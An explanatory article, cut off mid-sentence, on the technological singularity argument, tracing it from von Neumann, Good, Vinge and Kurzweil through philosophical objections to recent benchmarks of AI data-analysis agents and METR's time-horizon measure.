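# The singularity argument: whether machines could match human data analysis and pass a point beyond which the future cannot be predicted

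## What the argument says and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which machines that have surpassed people in intellectual work drive technical progress so fast that nobody can predict what follows. A few mathematicians, a statistician and a science-fiction novelist developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, and a popular book brought it to a wide public in 2005. By 2026, heads of AI companies were using the word to describe their own time. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July of that year that the singularity had arrived.

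The singularity argument is the reasoning that leads to such a point. It begins with what machines can do and ends with what people can know, in five steps:

1. A machine can match people at analysing data and reasoning from it.
2. It will then do this work faster than people do, and in many copies at once.
3. Building better machines is part of the work it can do.
4. Each improvement speeds the next by enough for progress to run away past a tipping point.
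5. Beyond that point nobody can predict the outcomes.

Step 1 concerns human-level data analysis, which means drawing correct and useful conclusions from data as well as a skilled person does. This includes choosing the question and checking the answer. For example, a statistician using hospital records to find out whether a drug works might have to notice that doctors gave it mostly to the sickest patients, correct for that, and find other records on which to test the result. A program that only fits a curve somebody else has chosen does a small part of this job.

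Step 2 increases the amount of analysis without changing its quality. An AI model is a computer file, so anyone with enough chips can run a thousand copies of it, and faster chips make each copy run faster.

In step 3, the machine works on AI research, which consists largely of running experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. That is data analysis in the sense of step 1, so a machine that satisfies step 1 should be able to do much of it. AI systems would then help build better AI systems, which would help build still better ones. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement.

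Step 4 is about the strength of the feedback, because such a loop can exist and still have little effect. Nuclear fission has a similar threshold. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The reaction grows without outside help if each split causes more than one other on average, and dies away if it causes fewer. The tipping point for AI is the level of feedback above which progress speeds up even if outside inputs such as money, staff and chips don't grow. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability driven by recursive self-improvement. Most writers expect it to lead to superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

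Steps 1 to 4 describe machines, while step 5 concerns what forecasters can know. Getting from step 4 to step 5 therefore requires a further premise that connects speed or superhuman ability with human ignorance. The word "outcomes" is also vague, because how far ahead people can forecast depends on what they are forecasting. Astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead, while meteorologists can forecast rain for a week or two. The prediction horizon is how far ahead people can forecast a stated kind of outcome better than by guessing.

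### Exponentials, singularities and horizons

Writers on the subject take much of their vocabulary from mathematics and physics, and often use it loosely.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so its percentage growth rate stays constant. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every two years reaches 1,024 after twenty years. An exponential never reaches infinity at any date, and it has no special point. Its graph seems to bend sharply upwards somewhere, but where it bends depends on the scale of the axes, and on a logarithmic scale the curve is a straight line. In the same remarks of July 2026, Altman placed the present on "one crazy exponential" without a single decisive tipping point. That describes an exponential correctly, but step 4 requires a tipping point.

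In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops being well behaved. The simplest example is 1/*x*, which grows without limit as *x* shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. A growth process has a finite-time singularity if its equation gives an infinite value at a definite date. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes an example that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. If *t* is the time in years since the start, speed at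 each doubling equals 4/(4 − *t*), which has the same shape as 1/*x* and becomes infinite at *t* = 4.

This growth is super-exponential, since its percentage rate keeps rising. Chalmers calls the process a speed explosion and treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, because the designers think faster but not better. He adds that known physics rules out the infinity, so a real process of this kind would stop at some physical limit. Yudkowsky later marked the article as obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

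Physicists use "singularity" for a place where their equations give infinite values, as the equations of general relativity do at the centre of a black hole. Many take the infinity as a sign that the theory has failed there. The event horizon is a boundary around the black hole from inside which no light or other signal can escape. Nothing becomes infinite at the horizon, and according to general relativity a traveller could fall through the horizon of a very large black hole without noticing anything unusual. A finite-time singularity is an extreme version of step 4. The event horizon is a metaphor for step 5 because it limits what observers outside can learn.

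### From von Neumann to Good

The first recorded use of "singularity" for the human future is in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and a pioneer of electronic computing, had died in February 1957. Ulam, his friend, recalled a conversation with him about ever-accelerating progress in technology and changes in how people live. In Ulam's paraphrase, the acceleration "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam's account of the conversation does not mention intelligent machines. In the sentence just before it, he reports that von Neumann worried people might one day lose interest in science.

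In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity, and comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. If the two men meant the term in this sense, the comparison fits unpredictability better than it fits runaway growth. But Ulam does not explain the phrase, and he may have meant only a complete break.

The connection with machines has a separate history. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The timeline dates the first account of an intelligence explosion to 1959 and credits it to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking.

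Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how engineers might build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby. For a little more money, they could build one with that of a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow. A note defines "explosive" as far faster than any science has moved before, so the explosion he described is finite. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but gave odds against it. An editor of the volume added in brackets that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

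The passage that later writers quote comes from Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argues, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

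The inference that the machine could design better machines is sound, because it follows from Good's definition, but the explosion requires more than that. A machine that met the definition might take ten years to produce a successor one per cent better than itself, and that successor might take eleven years to produce the next. Step 4 depends on the size of each improvement and the time it takes, and Good gives no figures for either.

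Good's definition also starts from a machine well above the human level, whereas step 1 requires only parity. He used an economic argument to get from one to the other. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no reason to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that stopping at ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that twice the expense would produce ultraintelligence. He also responded to a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He wrote that such a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

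Good mentions unpredictability only in passing. He asks who he is to guess what design principles the later machines will devise, and he expects society to change "in an unimaginable way". He doesn't argue for either remark. In the 1962 essay he had predicted much about the world after the explosion, including overpopulation once medicine had eliminated disease, and unemployment caused by efficient robots. He asserts steps 1 to 4 and does not rely on step 5.

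### Vinge and the word "singularity"

The word came from Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, in its entry *Singularity*, gives his short piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as its earliest example. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the piece as his "first in-print fling" at the subject, though he had used the term on a panel the year before. In *Omni* he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared the resulting transition to the impenetrable centre of a black hole. He was thinking partly of his own trade, and wrote that a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

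Ten years later, he set the idea out at length at a symposium sponsored by a NASA laboratory. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes Good and accepts the runaway, in which more intelligent beings create still more intelligent ones in less and less time. He calls this an "exponential runaway", though a process whose steps keep getting shorter can grow faster than any exponential. He complains that Good did not pursue the idea's most disturbing consequences. For Vinge, the singularity is the point at which "our old models must be discarded", because minds greater than human ones are now doing the inventing. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a 2007 talk, he said that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to present-day people as opera is to a flatworm.

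Vinge focused less on machines than Good did. His 1993 essay lists four possible routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Only the computer route plainly begins with step 1. But Vinge insisted that superhuman intellect of some kind was essential, whereas von Neumann, in his view, had been thinking of ordinary technical progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge thought, such progress would produce a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

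### Kurzweil and the long-run trends

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, reached a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His evidence is a set of long-run trends. The best known is the amount of calculation that a fixed sum of money buys, which he charts from about 1900 through mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The amount keeps rising as one technology replaces another. Kurzweil attributes this to what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that progress speeds up because engineers use each generation of technology to build the next. He extends these trends to predict dates for human-level machines and for the singularity.

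Kurzweil writes that people today would find life after the singularity hard to picture, but his method assumes that his trends continue through it and that growth, however fast, stays regular enough to forecast. Yudkowsky drew attention to this conflict in 2007. His classification, which Chalmers cites, distinguishes a school of accelerating change, associated with Kurzweil, from an "event horizon" school associated with Vinge and an "intelligence explosion" school associated with Good. Kurzweil's curves record the work of human engineers. If much more capable minds take over that work, as Good and Vinge expect, the earlier data give no obvious reason to trust the curves afterward. If the curves do hold, the break that Vinge describes has not happened, at least in what they measure.

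Vinge also drew on hardware trends, but for a different purpose. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) assumed a few more decades of exponential improvement in computing and asked what its most important application would be. His answer was creativity and intellect beyond the human level. In this account, better hardware makes the singularity possible, but the singularity itself is the arrival of a new kind of mind.

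Chalmers sorts the uses of "singularity" by strength. In a loose sense it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, and in a very strict sense it means a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. He prefers a moderate sense, an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not it reaches infinity. Journalists have used the word in a weaker sense. A 2011 *New Yorker* article, which the dictionary also quotes, describes the singularity as the moment when artificial intelligence becomes at least as strong as humankind, which is not far beyond step 1. So when an executive announces in 2026 that the singularity has arrived, it is unclear which step he means.

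### How today's models are trained and tested

Good guessed in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural net, handle ordinary language well, and learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. He imagined the artificial neurons connected by tiny radio transmitters, which nobody uses, but the rest is a fair outline of current practice.

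A neural network is a long series of simple calculations that use adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. To train such a model, a program feeds it text and has it assign a probability to every possible next word. The program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable, and repeats this over trillions of words. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving math problems or writing software, and the program adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely.

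All this takes compute, the amount of calculation, which researchers count in arithmetic operations (people also use the word for the chips that do the calculating). Companies need compute both to train a model and to run it. The supply available for running it determines how many copies can work at once and how fast, which is the subject of step 2. Researchers also need compute to test new designs. Compute could therefore be a bottleneck, an input that nobody can speed up and that limits the whole process. If so, step 4 could fail even if the machines were excellent researchers.

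Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark might consist of five hundred mathematical problems with known solutions, or a collection of faulty programs with tests that a correct repair will pass. Scores mislead if the tasks or their answers were in the training text, and a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once the best of them get nearly everything right. Benchmarks pose a further difficulty for step 1 because whoever writes one has already chosen the question and usually knows the answer. A high score therefore does not show whether the model could have found a question worth asking.

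### Accepting some steps and not others

A person can accept steps 1 to 4 and reject step 5, because a runaway process can still be partly predictable. Physicists can calculate roughly how much energy a runaway chain reaction in uranium will release, because it stops when the material has flown apart and they know what governs that. An intelligence explosion might also run into limits, in energy or chip speed, that forecasters could work out in advance. They might then know something about where it would end, even if they knew little about the path.

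Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use both "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" to mean a fairly rapid passage from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Their definition does not mention unpredictability. They also recommend ways to make a controlled explosion more likely than an uncontrolled one, advice that would be pointless if nobody could foresee any effect of present choices on the outcome.

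Step 5 also has a weaker form. In an online debate about Vinge's ideas, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Hanson found little to object to in Vinge's more careful phrase, "qualitatively less understandable", and thought the central issue was timing. A world that is harder to understand may still allow some forecasts, so a reader who agrees with Hanson here accepts a much weaker claim than step 5.

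Someone can also reject step 4 and still accept the unpredictability in step 5. Von Neumann, if Vinge read him correctly, expected ordinary progress to carry human affairs past the point where anyone could know what came next, with no self-improving machine involved. Weather and share prices are hard to forecast even without runaway growth. A person could hold that AI will improve steadily for decades, at a pace set by human researchers and new chip factories, and that millions of competent machines working in every science will still produce a world that nobody today can describe. This person would have to reword step 5, which places the unpredictability "beyond that point", because steady progress has no tipping point for the phrase to refer to.

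## Whether a machine could match human analysis in principle

Steps 2 to 4 all assume a machine that can analyse data as well as a skilled person. Several philosophers and mathematicians have argued that no such machine is possible. Most appeal to logic, mathematics or the nature of the mind, so test results alone won't settle the question. Chalmers set out two arguments for the opposite view premise by premise, one from copying the brain and one from evolution.

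### Copying the brain

Chalmers's emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

He concludes that human-level AI will exist within centuries unless something prevents it, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest. He counts an AI as human-level if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, which is a lower standard than the one in step 1. But engineers who could emulate an average person's brain could presumably also emulate a good statistician's.

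Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of parts that behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body seems to be a machine, and he sees no reason to exempt the brain. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He thinks this is possible because a computer can in principle simulate small-scale physical processes to any degree of accuracy. The third premise is true almost by definition, since he measures intelligence entirely by behaviour.

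Computing power may not be the main obstacle. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimate that simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations per second for a very simple model and 1.2 million for an electrically realistic one. A human brain has just under 10¹¹ neurons, so simulating all of them would take between 10¹⁴ and about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 managed 10¹⁶. More detailed models would need thousands of times more computing power. But researchers would also have to find out what to simulate, including which neurons connect to which and how the connections change as a person learns. In a later reply to his commentators, Chalmers guessed that good simulations of individual cells and their connections would arrive by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the remaining structure of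 the brain and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these estimates were not science. The emulation argument is about what is possible, and it gives no reason to expect human-level AI soon.

Most who reject this possibility outright deny that the brain is a machine or that anyone could emulate it. In *Introduction*, a survey of the commentaries on Chalmers's paper, Awret (2012) reports that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denied both, and that the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky doubted that a computer could simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. Plotnitsky may be right, but that would do little damage to the argument. Brains keep working through fevers, caffeine and the steady death of cells, so their competence can't depend on the exact position of every particle.

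Chalmers takes more seriously the objection that the mind is not physical and steers the neurons in ways no device could copy. He has some sympathy with the idea that consciousness is non-physical, but he finds little evidence that it steers neurons in this way, though he does not regard the question as closed.

### What evolution shows

The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without miracles, so people can produce human-level AI before long. Engineers should manage it much faster than evolution did because they start with foresight and intelligence, which evolution did not have.

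But all intelligent beings that evolved live on planets where evolution produced intelligence, however rare such planets are. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In the first, most planets with life go on to produce human-level intelligence. In the second, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does, and Earth was extremely lucky. People on Earth would see that evolution had produced intelligence here in either case, so it is not obvious that they can infer from this which possibility is true.

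Whether it does depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some chosen group, here everyone God created. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a one in a hundred chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. If the group is instead all evolved intelligent beings, every member will find that evolution produced intelligence, whether that is common or rare. The observation is equally likely in both cases, so it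 gives you no reason to favor either.

The self-indication assumption adds that your existence counts in favour of hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you looked at your door, you would already have thought tails a hundred times more likely than heads, and seeing a low number would bring you back to even odds. If easy evolution produces 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many beings like us as hard evolution does, the assumption multiplies the odds in its favour by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would overwhelm almost any evidence from biology. Some will take this as a reason to distrust the assumption. It also implies that anyone who gives any credence to the universe containing infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that it does.

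Self-sampling alone requires evidence that the selection effect does not bias. Observers must find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they need not find that anything like it evolved elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever on branches that split from the human line long ago. So the path from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal cannot have been extraordinarily hard, at least if these animals think in ways that evolution could have extended to the human level. They may not, and Shulman and Bostrom compare them with chess programs, which beat people at chess but are hard to adapt to anything else. All these animals also inherited the nervous system from a common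 ancestor, and as far as anyone knows it evolved only once.

The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took most of Earth's habitable period to evolve, since the expanding Sun will boil away the oceans in somewhat more than a billion years. If intelligence typically evolved quickly, it should have appeared much earlier. Carter inferred that it typically takes far longer than a planet has, so most planets never produce it. His model also limits how many hard steps there can have been, where a hard step is one that would normally take longer than the whole habitable period. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* grows as *t*ⁿ, so if there were many, nearly all the planets that produced intelligence would do so close to the end of the period. Humans appeared with about a fifth of the period left. With seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish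 this early is 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, and it falls with each further step. The model also implies that probably no more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since the human line split from that of chimpanzees, when most of what distinguishes human reasoning developed.

So evolution may not have needed extraordinary luck once nervous systems existed, but it remains to be shown that engineers can match it. One way would be to rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that all the animals alive at one time have about 10²⁵ neurons between them. To simulate a billion years of their activity in one year, at 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, a computer would need to perform 10³⁷ operations per second. With simpler or more detailed neuron models, the estimate ranges from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. A century of hardware improvement at the 2012 pace would not have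 made computers fast enough. Engineers could skip much of what evolution did, such as the long contest between immune systems and parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom did not know whether this would reduce the computation by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five. Engineers might instead find a shortcut through their own ingenuity, but the evidence for that has to come from somewhere other than evolution.

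Because of these doubts, Chalmers relied mainly on the emulation argument and gave the evolutionary one a secondary role. Neither argument is a prediction of how engineers will succeed. In his original paper, he also lists machine learning as a possible route, and that is the one AI companies have taken.

### Gödel's theorem

The oldest objection comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any formal system capable of basic arithmetic has a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in the system". If the system is consistent, the sentence is true and the system contains no proof of it.

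The British philosopher J. R. Lucas applied Gödel's incompleteness theorem to minds in 1961. A computer that produces mathematical truths works like a formal system, so it has a Gödel sentence that it can never prove. A human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true. This argument works against any computer, so Lucas concluded that no machine is equivalent to a human mind. He thus denied that the brain, or at least the mind, is a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose made a similar argument but accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism. He holds that it uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and so rejects the premise that people could emulate it on a computer.

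The weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that the sentence is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that it is true if the system is consistent, and the computer can prove that too. To know that the sentence is true, the mathematician would have to know that the system is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed this out in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. Nobody could inspect a program complex enough to reproduce a human mathematician and be sure that it contained no contradiction. Human insight into consistency is also unreliable. The logician Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on axioms he took to be sound, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that they led to a contradiction.

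In his 2010 paper, Chalmers instead replies that the singularity argument doesn't require the machine to be an ordinary computer. If the brain exploits unusual quantum processes, engineers could in principle build a device that exploits them too. This reply supports step 1 but leaves open the possibility that the chips in today's data centres will never be enough. The reply from consistency supports step 1 for those chips as well. Even if both replies failed, critics would still have to show that the missing ability matters outside mathematical logic, since a statistician who wants to know whether a drug works never has to recognise the truth of her own Gödel sentence.

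### Know-how without rules

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that experts don't work by following rules. Suppose an experienced analyst glances at a table of hospital stays, sees that a surprising number of patients went home on 1 January, and suspects that the software filled in that date whenever a clerk left the field blank. She could not have listed beforehand all the oddities she would notice. A programmer who tried to write her skill down as rules would need further rules for when each one applies, and more rules for applying those.

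Dreyfus's objection was a good one against the programs that AI researchers mostly built in 1972, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (first published in 2022), agree with him about those programs but find his reasons insufficient for their own, broader conclusion. But Dreyfus's argument rules out emulating a person only if the emulation has to be a set of such rules. Chalmers points out that the brain could be a mechanism that works below the level of symbols, as a neural network does, and that engineers could build mechanisms of the same kind. They have since done so on a very large scale. Nobody writes down the rules by which a language model continues a sentence, and the people who train it often cannot say how it does so.

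The remaining part of the objection is that skill depends on having a body and living among other people. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen made a similar argument against Chalmers, that a brain is inseparable from its surroundings. Chalmers answered that engineers could give the machine a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems. For data analysis the difficulty is more practical. Much of what the analyst knows about hospital records comes from working with the clerks who fill them in, and little of it is written down. A machine would have to get this knowledge some other way, perhaps by asking the clerks.

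### Understanding and performance

The American philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program cannot by itself amount to understanding. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese is alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the shapes that the book prescribes, and passes them back. His answers look like those of a native speaker, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what the man does.

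Searle called our bodies and brains machines, in a passage that Rapaport (2023) quotes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* He disputed the premise that an emulation of the brain would be intelligent. He argued that the program might reproduce everything the brain does and still lack a mind.

Many philosophers reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Rapaport makes the related argument that a good enough emulation of thinking could be thinking. A simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, but a simulation of information processing may itself process information. Searle rejected such replies, and the dispute continues.

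Step 1 doesn't depend on who is right, because the story of the room starts from the assumption that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. The room could instead be given hospital records and asked whether a drug works. If it allowed for how doctors chose the patients and got the answer right, it would have done the analysis, and patients would benefit just as much, whether or not the man inside understood anything. Improving a chip or a training method is also judged by results, so the lack of understanding wouldn't interrupt the later steps either. Chalmers likewise defines intelligence by behaviour, and notes that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world even if they weren't conscious.

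Good analysis may be impossible without understanding, because a system that only matches shapes would fail on cases unlike any it had met before. This objection differs from Searle's because it predicts worse answers, which testers could detect, whereas the lack of understanding Searle described would not affect the answers. His argument is relevant instead to whether such a machine could be conscious.

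### Complex systems

Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and Smith, a philosopher, make the broadest claim of impossibility. Saba (2022), in a review of their book, calls their argument perhaps the strongest ever made against human-level AI. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so their argument relies on neither Lucas's conclusion nor a non-physical mind. They argue that the only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. The brain is a complex system, and they say nobody can build such a model of a complex system. They conclude that human-level AI is impossible, and therefore so is the singularity. They also rule out machines with the general abilities of a crow.

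Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean something like the weather or a stock market. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, picks out seven features from their account. For example, the system's parts and their roles change, and so does the boundary between the system and its surroundings. Energy keeps flowing in, so the system never settles down. It is also chaotic, which means that a tiny difference at the start can grow into a large one later. In a passage Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith say that any approximation of such a system will deviate exponentially from reality.

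Landgrebe and Smith call this a mathematical impossibility and compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport objects that they never prove it. One of their examples of mathematical impossibility is the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop. Turing showed that no program can do this, by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that one could. For complex systems, Landgrebe and Smith offer a long survey of existing methods that fall short and cite eminent physicists who think no breakthrough is coming. This evidence supports the claim that nobody now knows how to model a brain exactly, which is much weaker than the claim that nobody ever could.

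They may well be right, though, that the brain is so chaotic that a digital copy of a particular person would soon diverge from the original. Such a copy would fail to predict what that person will do next, but it could still have human-level intelligence. Simon makes a similar distinction about hurricanes. Forecasters cannot predict to the minute when a particular storm will come ashore, but they can build models that produce storms with the typical behaviour of hurricanes. An engineer who wants human-level intelligence needs only the second kind of success. A copy of a statistician that diverged from her could still be a good statistician, just as she would be if she had slept differently last night. Chalmers asked only that an emulation reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, so an argument against exact prediction doesn't count against his premise.

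The claim that emulation is the only way matters even more. A machine might reach sound conclusions from data by processes quite unlike those in a brain, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. Rapaport, who worked in AI for decades, uses "emulation" for doing a task exactly as people do it and "simulation" for producing the same results by any method. He says most researchers want simulation. To rule that out as well, Landgrebe and Smith argue that any machine, however it works, would have to cope with a world full of complex systems, and that computers can only run mathematical models, which are never good enough for such systems.

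Simon replies that people do not have exact models of hurricanes or stock markets either. If getting by with rough and often mistaken approximations counts as coping, computers can cope too, and computer models are the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes. If coping requires more than that, people cannot cope, and the standard is higher than human. He also mentions spaceflight, where NASA's DART probe hit its asteroid even though no general formula gives the exact motion of three bodies under gravity. Likewise, the statistician working with the hospital records estimates an average effect rather than predicting the course of each patient's illness. She says how uncertain the estimate is, and she is sometimes wrong. A machine that did this as well as she does would satisfy step 1.

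Landgrebe and Smith could still argue that a system must be complex in their sense to be intelligent, whether or not it copies a brain. Simon sees no clear reason why an artificial system could not be complex in this way. A neural network in training already shows several of the seven features, and if silicon proved unsuitable, researchers could use lab-grown clusters of living nerve cells.

They made one claim that can be checked directly, which is that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. In 2023, Rapaport remarked that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released the previous November, arguably did respond appropriately, though he distinguished this from understanding language. No existing theorem rules out such systems in advance, so researchers have to build and test a trained network to find out how far it can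 go.

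## How close present systems come to human-level analysis

Data analysis consists of several jobs, and machines are much better at some of them than at others. A statistician using hospital records to find out whether a drug works has to choose a question the records can answer, collect and clean the records, pick a method, do the calculation, interpret the result, and notice if something has gone wrong.

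Machines have calculated better than people since the first electronic computers. Software can now also make some of the choices about method. If the aim is prediction, a program can fit hundreds of models to part of a dataset and keep whichever best predicts the rest. This doesn't work for the question about the drug, because the data don't show what would have happened to the treated patients without it. A model that predicts deaths accurately may still make the drug look deadly because doctors gave it to the sickest patients.

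Performance on data cleaning is also mixed. A program finds duplicate records and impossible dates faster and more reliably than a person, but it takes some knowledge of hospitals to suspect that "1 January" means a clerk left the field blank. Researchers disagree about how well AI systems can do this kind of work, choose questions, interpret results and catch their own mistakes.

The parts also depend on one another. If a system does each of the six jobs correctly nine times out of ten, and its mistakes are independent, it will get the whole analysis right only about 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). An analyst who notices that a result looks wrong can go back and repair the earlier step, so noticing errors matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests.

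### Which humans count

"Human level" can mean the level of the median person, an expert, or an expert in every field. The median person has never fitted a statistical model, so a system could beat the median person at data analysis and still be useless to a hospital. Step 1 requires a machine to match an expert in data analysis, but not to have expertise in every field, which no human has. A machine that matched the best cancer doctor, economist and chip designer would already have a wider range than any person has had.

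Present systems are hard to place on any of these scales because their abilities are so uneven. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into an index. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Differences between kinds of work can be far larger. The nonprofit METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that the tasks models could handle were 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involved looking at a computer screen than for writing software, partly because the models' visual abilities were weak.

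### Tests of data analysis

Older benchmarks of data analysis mostly test programming. DS-1000, a 2022 benchmark included in the overview in *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (2026), has a thousand problems and checks the model's code by running it against test cases. Newer benchmarks test agents, which are language models with software that lets them run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. In *DSGym* (2026), an agent passes an analysis task if its answer matches the stored one, allowing for small numerical differences. In prediction contests, it gets credit for beating the median entry or earning a medal. All of these tests supply the question, so they don't measure whether a system can choose one itself.

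Hughes (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, tested more of the job, using 40 complete projects that ran from formulating a question through collecting and analysing data to presenting the findings. An automated grader marked the models' work against a rubric for each project. The results varied considerably between models. Hughes concluded that AI could match good undergraduates, though less consistently on tasks that needed judgement, and that somebody would have to verify the work. A good undergraduate is much better at data analysis than the median person but much worse than the skilled analyst of step 1.

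*DSAgentBench* (2026), the most realistic of these tests, has agents fetch data, analyse them and build models on an ordinary computer desktop, moving between several programs as an office worker would. Even the strongest agents completed few of the tasks. The paper reviews 604 attempts by commercial models and 150 by open-source ones, and finds that agents had trouble locating things on the screen, coordinating their tools and reasoning through repeated rounds of analysis.

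Trouble reading the screen is unlikely to be the only reason agents score low on such a test, because the commercial agents did only modestly better when the researchers also gave them a text description of the screen. The study appeared in August 2026, just before GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the best in the world at using a computer. On one set of computer tasks, the company reports 72.6 per cent for Astra and 65.7 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If that is right, agents may now have less trouble using the desktop, but the figures don't show whether they reason any better about the data.

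### Time horizons

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, because a percentage score doesn't show how hard the tasks were. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks against the clock. It then has each AI agent attempt every task six times and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

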